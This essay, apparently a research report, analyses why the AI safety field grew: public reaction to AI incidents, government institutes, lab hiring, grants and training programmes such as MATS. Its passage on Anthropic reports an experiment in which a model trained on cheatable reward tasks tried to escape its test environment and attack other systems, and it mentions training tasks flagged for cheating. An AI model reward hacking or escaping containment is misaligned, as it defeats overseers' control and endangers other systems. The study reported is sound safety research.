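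In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Campaigners provide the clearest measurements of public reaction. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a London news report, reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI was also holding protests in three European capitals that week, which probably prompted some of the sign-ups.

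The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week that autumn as it had in the whole previous year. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Shor said AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Both the poll and the sign-up figures stop near the peak, so they can't show how quickly interest faded.

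That decay will be hard to measure cleanly because new events kept happening. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that other AI companies reported worrying incidents of their own after OpenAI's disclosure. Attention had also been rising beforehand. A London march in the months before the July incident drew about 300 people at its peak, roughly ten times the turnout of the previous summer. A photograph in Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) shows demonstrators on a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face's announcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes protests against data centres across the United States that month. Some of the new volunteers might have joined without the Hugging Face incident.

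None of this shows that more people have become safety researchers. PauseAI recruits campaigners, and comparable figures for research applications, donations or hiring since July don't seem to be public. The 681 people who signed up in one week equal about 60% of McAleese's estimate of full-time staff at safety organisations in 2025, so even a few of them moving into research could have a noticeable effect. But they would have to compete for the same scarce posts. The conference record doesn't yet reflect any effect of the incident, because its 2026 papers were submitted beforehand. Papers by newly alarmed researchers should start to appear in 2027.

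### Growth that came before ChatGPT

ChatGPT can't have started the growth of AI safety, because the field was already growing before its release. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh) found publications increasing from 2016. Its database search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and most of the 383 papers it kept must date from before the release. McAleese's estimate of 400 staff is for 2022, when ChatGPT was public for only the last month. Many of the organisations also existed before ChatGPT. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research as starting or taking off in 2021.

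AI research in general also sped up before ChatGPT. Contaldi dates an acceleration in arXiv submissions to mid-2022 and attributes it to AI research within computer science. Outside computer science, submissions grew by a steady 8% a year until 2025.

Defenders of the outside-driver explanation can reply that ChatGPT was only the latest in a series of advances. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had been improving rapidly since the early 2010s, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that this progress partly caused the increase they found. They didn't test this, but the subjects of the papers they reviewed offer some support. One of the four main clusters of terms in their review concerns attacks on deep neural networks, which researchers could hardly have studied before those networks worked well. However, the largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, which worried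 engineers long before deep learning.

The reply may also explain too much, because AI has improved every year since 2012 and there would be a recent advance to credit whenever safety research grew. Publications began to rise in 2016, the year that Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its focus areas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a research agenda. Deep learning, new funding and the field's own efforts could each explain the increase.

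The outside-driver explanation is easier to test if it also predicts that models many people can use cause faster growth than models few people can use. The conference papers fit this prediction. Safety's share of Silva's papers grew by roughly a third a year between 2020 and the average for 2021 and 2022, then by about 170% in the year to 2024 and 60% in the year to 2025. The early rate is based on only 160 papers, so it could easily be off by a lot, but probably not by enough to match the jump in 2024.

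The staff figures fit much less well. McAleese's estimates show no clear acceleration in technical staff, which grew 28% a year up to 2022 and between 16% and 30% a year since. The estimates are rough, but they should still show an acceleration if ChatGPT and the letters had drawn people into technical safety jobs at anything like the rate at which papers multiplied.

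## Lab hiring, government institutes and grant money

Safety organisations receive far more applications than they have posts, so the number of researchers depends heavily on funding for new posts. A government, an AI company or a large donor can create dozens in a year with one budget decision. Budgets are easier to date and measure than public concern, but they aren't entirely external to the field. People from the field helped to found the government institutes, and much of the philanthropic money comes from donors who were already worried about AI.

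### Government institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. Both governments wanted staff who could test powerful models themselves instead of relying on the developers. The European Union opened its AI Office in June 2024, mainly to enforce the AI Act, its broad law on artificial intelligence.

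The UK AI Security Institute, the best funded of the three, puts its budget at £66 million a year and offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. It has tested more than 30 advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science ministry that housed it. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, mentions £240 million of government money in 2025, which would last three to four years at the current budget.

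In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, but gave no period or number of posts (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*). Dividing the institute's budget by 100 staff gives a cost of about £660,000 a year per technical post. At that rate, the money would pay for roughly 180 people for one year or 60 for three. That cost includes computing and support staff, so the real number of posts could be quite different.

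Outside events probably contributed to this increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report, says that pressure on governments had grown after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. But the institute's money was one item in a large package that also paid for chip design and investment in British AI companies, so the institute might have received some of its money without the incidents. The package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory will not study whether AI is safe, so counting its staff as safety researchers would inflate the total.

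The American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which is still small for a country with most of the leading AI companies. The centre has lost staff and has no permanent leader.

The purpose of the US AI Safety Institute has also changed. In June 2025 the government replaced it with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. It has since renamed the centre again, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. NIST, the centre's parent agency, now lists protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation among the centre's tasks. Staff counts from 2024 and 2026 might therefore be similar even though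 the staff do rather different work.

Congress may give the centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, also proposed an amendment raising the funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because he couldn't know exactly what the centre would need. FedScoop quotes him saying that the Hugging Face hack underscored the urgency of the centre's mission. The committee had voted before the hack, so the hack gave Obernolte a new argument for a bill that was already advancing.

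The EU's AI Office took longer than planned to reach 140 staff. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work 18 days later. Many of them must have been existing officials, since the office could not have recruited 140 people in that time. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later put the figure at just over 125, with another 35 posts planned. The office passed 140 only around the time of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and just over 40 of those staff worked in the AI safety unit.

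Enforcement of the AI Act is now creating more posts. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, and companies that break the rules can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the regulation and safety units have 71 people combined and that about 40 more positions are expected in 2027. The European Commission (2026) is recruiting for these units on one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total.

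A law creates steadier demand for staff than a news story does, because the legal duties remain after public attention fades. Laws that will require audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, should add jobs at auditors and at the companies they audit. Many will be compliance jobs, so they are more likely to expand the non-technical side of the field than its research.

### How much of the growth came from governments

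In the 2025 staff count, the British institute had 75 FTEs (50 technical and 25 non-technical), the European AI Office had 50 and the American centre had 10. None of these bodies existed in 2022, so all 135 FTEs count as growth, about a fifth of the roughly 700 that the field added after that year.

The three government bodies' share may be more than a fifth, because some of the 700 came from using a longer list of organisations, several of which already existed in 2022. Organisations that opened after 2022 account for only about 440 of the staff in the later count, and the government bodies make up about 31% of those. But 31% is too high, because it leaves out any hiring by older organisations such as Anthropic. If the staff guesses are right, the share is between a fifth and 31%.

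The September 2025 count's guess of 50 technical staff at Britain's institute was probably too low. DSIT reported more than 100 in July 2026, and although the institute may have hired many people in between, it is unlikely to have doubled in ten months. Using 100 would raise the government total to 185 out of a gain of 750, or about a quarter.

The estimate of 50 for Europe looks more reasonable, since it falls between the roughly 40 people in the safety unit and the 71 in the two units most concerned with enforcement. The European Commission's office also employs lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and its total staff is nearly three times the estimate.

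The American figure is the hardest to check because the centre doesn't seem to publish its headcount. If it spent as much per technical post as the British institute, $10 million would pay for about 12 people. That is close to the guess of 10, but the calculation is crude because the two bodies may spend very different shares of their budgets on computing.

Governments had the largest effect on non-technical work. The three bodies account for 85 of the 195 people (44%) at non-technical organisations that opened after 2022. This helps to explain why non-technical staff grew much faster than technical staff, but part of the difference comes from how staff are classified. All 50 AI Office staff are counted as non-technical, although Agence Europe reports that most of the safety unit has a technical background, often in cybersecurity. Counting them as technical would raise the growth of technical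 staff from 26% a year to about 29%, using the rounded totals.

### AI companies

AI companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so much less information is available about their hiring. The 2025 staff count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 people are about 15% of all technical staff. The count also lists 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic, which certainly has people working on policy.

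The count applies 2025 headcounts to earlier years, so it can't show how many people the companies have hired since 2023. For example, it lists Anthropic with 40 safety staff in 2021, when the company was new.

Paper counts are a poor measure of the size of a lab's safety staff. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 107 include DeepMind researchers, 74 include OpenAI researchers and 51 include Anthropic researchers. OpenAI has more papers than Anthropic, though its estimated safety staff is less than half the size. Some authors probably work outside safety teams, and company researchers often join or mentor university-led projects.

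Companies also decide what their staff may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes lawyers and communications staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and says this affected which projects people were willing to start. A company could therefore double its safety team without publishing more research.

Anthropic has shown how quickly a company can move people into safety-related work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, beginning in early April, the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

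Those 150 engineers equal about 14% of the field in the 2025 staff count, and nearly four times its estimate of Anthropic's technical safety staff. Counting them as safety researchers would make the field appear to grow by about 14% in April and shrink again by summer. Since most returned after about three months, they contributed fewer than 40 person-years of work.

A new model prompted the move, and public alarm had little to do with it. Anthropic says it acted because Mythos was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it, and because the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its older security controls. Most of the work was over before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, although Fortune (2026) reported the move in September alongside news of rogue agents, which could suggest that the summer's incidents had caused it.

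I wouldn't count these engineers as safety researchers. They reduced the number of accounts with access to the models, blocked outgoing internet traffic and replaced old infrastructure. This makes it harder for someone to steal a dangerous model or for a model to escape, but it is mostly conventional computer security. Reliability and privacy work is even less connected to the risks the field studies.

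The researchers who moved to safeguards have a better claim to count toward the growth of safety research, although Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or what they produced. The same post describes work that is plainly research, a test of whether flawed training makes models misbehave. Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks on which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public models behaved much better. Other companies can use that finding, whereas a blocked network connection protects only Anthropic.

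Headcounts also leave out some safety work. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and asked the staff who had built them to test and repair them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. Anthropic believes this may have prevented more serious misbehaviour, though it has an interest in judging its own repairs favourably. A staff count would probably list the people who made these repairs as ordinary engineers.

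Job titles aren't a reliable way to count safety staff either. Anthropic's vacancies page, *Join our team*, lists an infrastructure engineer and a privacy research engineer for the Safeguards team, as well as researchers for Alignment Science. Counting only the researchers would miss people who make their experiments possible, while counting everybody would include staff who keep ordinary products running.

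### Grant money

Philanthropic funding has grown greatly, but estimates of the amount differ. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI from January 2024 to around the end of 2025. Manifund estimates $409 million for 2025 alone. Coefficient itself reports $351 million in commitments for 2025, so Transformer's total probably covers a narrower category or only the grants that had appeared in public records.

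Even the lower figure, spread over two years, is at least twice Toby Ord's estimate of global spending on reducing AI risk in 2020. Coefficient Giving became even more important after the collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange in 2022 eliminated another major donor.

One decision by the foundation can involve more money than most governments budget for this area. Its planned increase for 2026 is about $650 million, roughly eight times the British institute's annual budget. Safety organisations probably can't hire fast enough to match that increase, and some of the money will pay for computing or for work over several years. The commitments therefore reflect what donors hope to fund, and how much of it they could fund will become clear later from staff figures.

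Little of this money can be traced directly in the conference record. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 120 (about 5%) credit Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. It is by far the most often credited philanthropic funder. Ten papers credit the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute.

That understates its influence. The count covers only funders that authors thanked in the first part of their acknowledgments, and a donor's money often reaches researchers through a training programme. MATS, one such programme, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation in the count. Transformer reports that training programmes such as MATS and ARENA depend on a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Open Philanthropy's money may therefore have made a MATS fellow's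 paper possible even if the paper doesn't mention it.

About 600 of the conference papers have a confirmed link to a tracked organisation or funder, including 16% of the 2026 papers. Even with a generous allowance for unrecorded links, direct support from these sources would not account for most of the papers. Donors could have influenced the others by making the subject respectable, but a grant can't have directly funded research by someone with no connection to its recipients.

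Grants explain more of the growth in staff. Transformer notes that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field rely on donors worried about advanced AI. If those donors had spent their money elsewhere, many of the organisations in the staff count would be much smaller or wouldn't exist.

### Displacement

When an AI company or government institute hires someone from a safety nonprofit, the number of people in the field stays the same. This displacement can make the direct effect of a budget look larger than it is.

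Public career histories suggest that government institutes often fill senior posts by drawing people away from existing labs and research organisations. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the American centre, had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. Jan Brauner, the first person to join the European safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

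Early recruiters often treated experience at AI companies as an advantage. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* praised the British institute for hiring, within three months of its founding, people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Some of them may have previously worked on making models more capable, in which case their move added to safety research, but others were already doing safety work.

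Leaders are a poor sample, however, because an institute would choose them from the best-known people in the field. The British institute says only that its technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofits. None of the three bodies seems to have published a breakdown of its staff's previous jobs, so it is unclear how many of the 135 posts went to newcomers.

New organisations can also make the field seem to grow when they take over existing work. The 2025 staff count lists METR, which tests what advanced models can do, as having 31 staff and a founding date of 2023. Transformer reports that METR began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and that its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies. Anyone already working on that project was not new to the field when METR was founded.

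The effect of a new post on the size of the field depends as much on what happens to the employee's old job as on where the employee came from. If the British institute hires a researcher from a nonprofit, and the nonprofit fills the vacancy with a graduate of a training programme, the field still gains one person, though at the nonprofit. There is no gain if the nonprofit leaves the post empty or closes it.

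Junior posts should be fairly easy to refill. According to Transformer, applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reports that people from its 2025 programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British institute. Programmes like these let employers grow without hiring only from one another.

Senior researchers are harder to replace. Organisations already leave posts open for months because they lack people who can supervise others, so an institute that hires an experienced researcher may also reduce the number of juniors the previous employer can train. The institute may make up for this by training juniors itself, and the researcher might achieve more there with early access to the latest models.

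If, hypothetically, a third of the 135 government staff had come from other safety organisations, and those organisations had filled only half of the vacancies, about 22 posts would have stayed empty. The government bodies would then have added about 113 people to the field, or 16% of its growth since 2022 instead of 19%. Government budgets would still account for a sizeable minority of the growth in staff unless displacement were much more severe or considerably reduced the training of new researchers.

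## The case that the field now feeds its own growth

Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) starts from the point that funding can create posts but not the people able to fill them. It argues that people who start organisations and training programmes matter so much because their work multiplies. A new researcher does one person's research, whereas a new training programme may produce dozens of researchers, some of whom later train or hire others.

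Kidd estimates that "deployed research talent", meaning people working as safety researchers, is growing 25% a year. At that rate the field would be about six times larger in eight years. The ten- to hundredfold growth he has in mind over the same period would take 33% to 78% a year, and he doesn't think ordinary hiring can deliver that. He wants founders to have more status, money and advice, and grantmakers to stop holding back young organisations. As an example of the caution he dislikes, he cites an influential 2022 memo that opposed mass recruitment on the grounds that it would dilute the field's quality.

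Kidd is a leader of MATS and acknowledges that he has an interest in this conclusion. He also describes the post as "a lot of hot takes". But MATS has published a good deal of data about itself, which readers can use to check how well the multiplier works in at least one case.

### Trainees who become mentors

MATS started with a pilot for about five people chosen from an introductory course on AI safety, including Kidd. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalls joining the staff straight afterwards and expanding the programme. Oliver Zhang, one of the two people he credits with starting MATS, left to co-found the Center for AI Safety.

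MATS first took open applications in summer 2022. A year later it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). In summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it planned for 120 and 100 in summer 2026. Under that plan, the number of fellows doubles between 2023 and 2026, growing 26% a year, while the number of mentors rises more than sixfold. Mentors often share projects, so the programme can't teach six times as many people. Still, it has no trouble finding researchers who want to teach. It accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

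Some MATS mentors are former fellows, including Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland. Hobbhahn now leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Hoogland leads Timaeus, an interpretability group. MATS reported at the time that alumni also graded the research plans of its winter 2023–24 cohort.

These cases show that the loop exists, but not how strong it is. Its strength depends on how many newcomers the average alumnus goes on to train, and a few prominent people can make that average look higher than it is. The loop is also slow, because a fellow takes up a senior researcher's time for months and may need years of experience before supervising anyone else. Most people who have gone through MATS therefore can't have had much effect on the next generation yet.

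### Where the alumni go

MATS reported in a 2025 advertisement that 80% of the alumni who graduated before that year work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded still-active start-ups in the field. In the interview, Kidd applied the 80% to all 446 fellows up to that point, including people who had finished only months earlier. He noted that some of them are independent researchers living on grants.

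MATS collected these figures itself, and people who left the field have less reason to stay in touch. MATS (2026) warns that its late 2025 survey of 123 alumni is heavily skewed towards those who are engaged and successful. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines people who were nearly certain with people who were merely unsure.

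MATS counts more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, a large number for such a small field. Almost all of them must have joined the field since 2022, so they would equal more than a quarter of the roughly 700 people it added over the following three years. Government bodies account for a similar share, but the two shares overlap and shouldn't be added together. An alumnus at the British institute counts in both, because the government created the post and MATS trained the person who filled it.

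If the institute could have hired somebody equally good without MATS, the programme changed who got the job but not the size of the field. Kidd would reply that posts do stay open for lack of good candidates. If so, training programmes enlarge the field by filling those posts, and the size of the effect depends on how many there are.

### Alumni who start organisations

There is a stronger case that founders cause growth, because they create jobs as well as fill them. At most about 350 fellows had graduated before 2025, so the 10% who co-founded start-ups were at most about 35 people, and some of them founded one together. That proportion is still high for a programme that lasts a few months. Mentors in winter 2023–24 thought that 16% of the fellows they assessed could found a safety research organisation.

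The 2025 staff count also supports Kidd on this point. Organisations that opened after 2022, excluding the three government bodies, have about 300 staff in that count, or more than two-fifths of the field's growth since then. Some of these people, including several at METR, already worked in the field, so the true contribution is smaller.

One reader argued, against Kidd, that anyone who only wants the field to be bigger should join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire a great many people. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more by starting something new. They disagree partly about which work counts, because the reader thinks much of what the large companies call safety research has achieved little.

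Most nonprofits in the field depend on grants from a few donors, so an alumnus who starts one is mainly finding a use for money that Coefficient Giving or another funder had already decided to spend. If the donors stopped giving, this loop would stop too, except for start-ups that earn revenue or attract private investors. MATS still plans to produce more founders, and its *Autumn 2026* programme includes, for the first time, a track on founding organisations and building the field.

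### Shared tools and academic respectability

People already in a field can make it easier to enter by giving away what they have built. The Center for AI Safety gave researchers free use of its computing cluster, and Britain's institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models. One MATS research group now prefers applicants who already know such tools. MATS also provides computing, and Kidd says fellows hardly ever run out of it.

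All this plausibly shortens a newcomer's first project, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The tools that lower the barrier most may come from outside the field. Kidd expects AI coding assistants to keep reducing the technical skill that safety research requires, and AI companies build those for the whole software industry. Easier entry could therefore be an outside driver that looks like internal feedback.

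Publication at major conferences may also encourage further growth. Kidd says that until recently AI safety had "poor academic legibility", meaning that university researchers couldn't easily recognise it as proper research. A doctoral student took a risk by working on it. Once ICML and NeurIPS accept hundreds of safety papers a year, the student can build an ordinary academic career on the subject. Researchers who publish those papers go on to review and supervise others. MATS says its researchers have produced more than 115 papers with over 5,200 citations.

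The conference record fits this explanation. Most of the recent safety papers have no confirmed link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so their authors probably came to the subject through ordinary academic routes. But ChatGPT gave academics a new subject at about the same time, which would have produced the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether safety research spread fastest in departments where colleagues had already published it. This would be feasible because the papers list their authors' institutions.

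### Interest and the places to absorb it

Kidd's main evidence that something is holding the field back is that applications to MATS are growing faster than the number of working researchers. Applications to become a mentor rise 1.5-fold each year, and applications to become a fellow rise faster still, while the number of working researchers rises only 1.25-fold. If the growth rates for mentor applications and working researchers held for four years, the number of would-be mentors per working researcher would roughly double.

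The gap suggests that interest is growing faster than the field's capacity to absorb it. If so, the field can grow only as fast as it creates places, however many people its members inspire to apply. Kidd blames a shortage of founders and the high standard that employers set. That standard is partly due to a lack of supervisors (one manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them), which leads employers to want recruits who will soon be able to manage others. He also says that Anthropic's alignment science team is tripling each year and that FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, is doubling. If the field is growing by 25%, these teams must be exceptions or be recruiting partly from other safety organisations.

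The two rates measure slightly different things. Kidd's 25% comes from McAleese's staff count, which is uncertain, while the 1.5 describes one programme's popularity with people mostly already in the field. MATS has also started to advertise, and it held its first open round for mentors only shortly before the interview. Applications from would-be fellows are a better guide to interest from outside the field. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts.

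| Cohort | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Adding each summer's applications to those of the following winter gives 2,062 for the first year and 2,750 for the second, a rise of 33%. In the interview, Kidd gave a range of 40% to 70% a year, depending on the method. Interest is still growing faster than the field on these figures, but by much less than he suggests.

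Kidd's acceptance rate for summer 2025 suggests that applications to MATS had levelled off by summer 2026, although the 2026 figure looks like a sharp acceleration. Kidd says that MATS accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, which implies about 2,300 applicants for 98 fellows. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) lists 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, after removing duplicates.

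Both comparisons can be right because MATS redesigned its application process between the 2025 and 2026 counts. The 2025 count seems to include only people who finished every stage, since Kidd's acceptance rate of about 7% for that group implies some 1,400 people, close to the 1,454 in the table. The 2026 count includes everyone who submitted the first form, before any screening. MATS probably also recorded education differently, because the share of applicants with doctorates drops from 28% to 8% between the last two cohorts and the education levels for 2026 add up to only 75%.

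Comparing first-stage forms is fairer, and their number did not grow between the two summers. This is a little surprising, because MATS (2026) had shortened the application to between one and two hours, which should have attracted more people. However, the first form in 2025 may have asked for less and so drawn more casual applicants. Applications grew 48% between the two winters, the last comparison that the redesign didn't affect. They were therefore still rising in late 2025 and may have levelled off in 2026, but one redesigned round isn't enough to tell.

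Counts of applications also overstate the number of interested people. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, which leaves roughly 1,630 newcomers. Repeat applications are a sign of commitment, but they are also to be expected when a field turns away most people who want to join.

MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, which it describes as a way to expand capacity (MATS, 2026). If cohorts stay the same size, this will create about 50% more places a year. A new residency programme will take up to 30 more people annually. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, or 5.7% of applicants. Its acceptance rate had fallen for years, from 33% in 2022, before this rise.

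This eases the shortage of training places, but if organisations hire no faster, the shortage may just move to jobs. The next applicant counts will also be harder to interpret, because a third cohort spreads applicants over more rounds. The winter 2027 round could still provide an early measure of whether the attack on Hugging Face's systems led people to apply for research training, because it closed on 6 September, about seven weeks after the company disclosed the attack (MATS, 2026).

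### Whether the field created its own demand

A bolder claim is that AI safety researchers helped cause the outside events usually credited with the field's growth. Kidd doesn't make this argument, but one of his readers came close by asking whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered with a list of nonprofits, training programmes and small companies. If the reader is right, some of what looks like outside demand is internal feedback with a long delay.

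The most striking example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and many of them saw it as a step towards AI systems that do what people want. Without this or similar training, ChatGPT would have continued the user's text as GPT-3 did, and far fewer people would have found it useful.

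But other companies were approaching the same result by different means. By 2021 Google had built LaMDA, a conversational model that it improved by training on examples people had rated, without reinforcement learning. The abilities of the model behind ChatGPT came mostly from its scale, to which safety research contributed little. Safety researchers probably made a popular chatbot arrive sooner, perhaps by a year or two, and behave better. That could have made the surge in safety papers start earlier, but a surge would very likely have come anyway.

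Anthropic is a stronger example, because it's hard to imagine it existing without the field. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were in the group that left OpenAI to found the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded AI safety for years, led its first funding round.

Anthropic's direct contribution to the number of safety researchers is modest. Its 40 technical safety staff are about 7% of the 2025 count, and some of them would have done similar work elsewhere. Its full effect is probably larger, because it also supplies many MATS mentors, whose fellows often stay in safety research. Safety researchers helped to create Anthropic, but its size has depended on customers and investors who want capable models and now pay for most of what it does.

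Advocates' influence on the government institutes varied by country. It was considerable in Britain, since the extinction statement reached the prime minister six months before the summit and the new institute drew its leaders from the field. Researchers had already worked out what such an institute should test. But although some of them had been warning about advanced AI for a decade, the government acted only after millions of people had used a chatbot.

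The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, mainly to protect the safety and rights of people using products that contain AI. The EU would probably have needed some kind of enforcement office even without AI safety advocates, although they may have influenced the rules for the most powerful models. In the United States, Christiano's appointment shows that the field had influence at the start, but little of it survived the centre's change of purpose.

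### Field-building elsewhere

Well before most of this growth, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a study of how other young fields had grown. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it was in 2016, and wrote that the foundation was most likely to apply the lessons there. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, workshops, courses and research centres, often work. He also found that fields differ greatly in how much they owe to their own efforts rather than outside conditions.

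His conclusions are tentative. He stresses that most of the case studies are quick impressions. He also found some of the candidates in collections of philanthropic success stories, which would make deliberate field-building look more reliable than it is.

The closest parallel to MATS comes from law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by Steven Teles, attributes much of the field's early success to one academic organiser, Henry Manne. Manne ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and a fellowship that paid economists to take law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars.

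The spread of law and economics also shows how respectability can feed growth. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes in the subject, other leading law schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more programmes opened between 1986 and 1989. A single foundation paid for them, however, so this loop needed outside money, as the loops in AI safety do. Money alone wasn't enough. In the same period, conservative donors spent millions on public-interest law firms that won little because they were organised by region and tied to local businesses.

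American environmentalism grew differently. Between 1965 and 1970, the proportion of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to pollution rose from 17% to 53%. About half of the 30 leading national environmental organisations in one later study were founded between 1967 and 1973. Foundations gave many of them start-up money, but Muehlhauser judges that the movement owed more to ordinary supporters than to donors' plans. These dates complicate Kidd's argument, because if people found organisations in response to a surge of public concern, the surge causes some of the growth that he credits to founders. Many AI safety organisations also opened soon after ChatGPT's release.

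Advocacy can also fail for decades. Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, has had committed supporters since the 1960s but had preserved only about 250 people when Muehlhauser wrote. Its advocates sought publicity before doing much science and were dismissive of the cryobiologists whose support they needed. Muehlhauser suspects this slowed the field, though he says doubts about whether cryonics can work may be the whole explanation. AI safety advocates did not alienate machine-learning researchers, or at least not for long, since machine-learning conferences now publish AI safety research.

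Bioethics grew through both outside events and deliberate effort. In the 1960s and 1970s, heart transplants and the Tuskegee scandal, in which researchers had left men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to take up. Theologians and philosophers took them up instead, with about $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other funders. One new institute, at Georgetown University, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, no American medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

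Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he says this is hard to know. He quotes the historian Robert Baker, who compares the United States with European countries. These had the same new treatments and faced the same dilemmas, but their medical associations kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained minor figures. Events alone weren't enough to produce the field in Europe, but American bioethicists would have had far less to offer without those events. If AI safety grew in the same way, its growth can't be divided into shares for ChatGPT, budgets and training programmes that add up to 100%, because each would have achieved less without the others.

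## Can the shape of the growth curve tell the causes apart?

A growth curve can't show whether outside events or the field's own recruiting produced it, because either can generate the same yearly numbers. Statisticians can sometimes separate the two in records such as stock market trades or cases of an infectious disease, but their methods need the date of every event. AI safety has only rough headcounts for a few years. Researchers who studied how doctors adopt drugs and how inventors respond to energy prices made more progress by measuring the outside influence directly.

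### One path, three explanations

Suppose a field grows in two ways. Each current researcher brings in r new ones a year on average, by training, hiring or inspiring them, and another m people arrive for reasons unrelated to the field's size. Then:

next year's size = (1 + r) × this year's size + m

Here r is the strength of internal feedback, after subtracting people who leave, and m is the outside inflow.

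Steady growth of 40% a year between the 2022 and 2025 staff counts gives 400, 560, 784 and 1,098. Three quite different histories would produce this same path.

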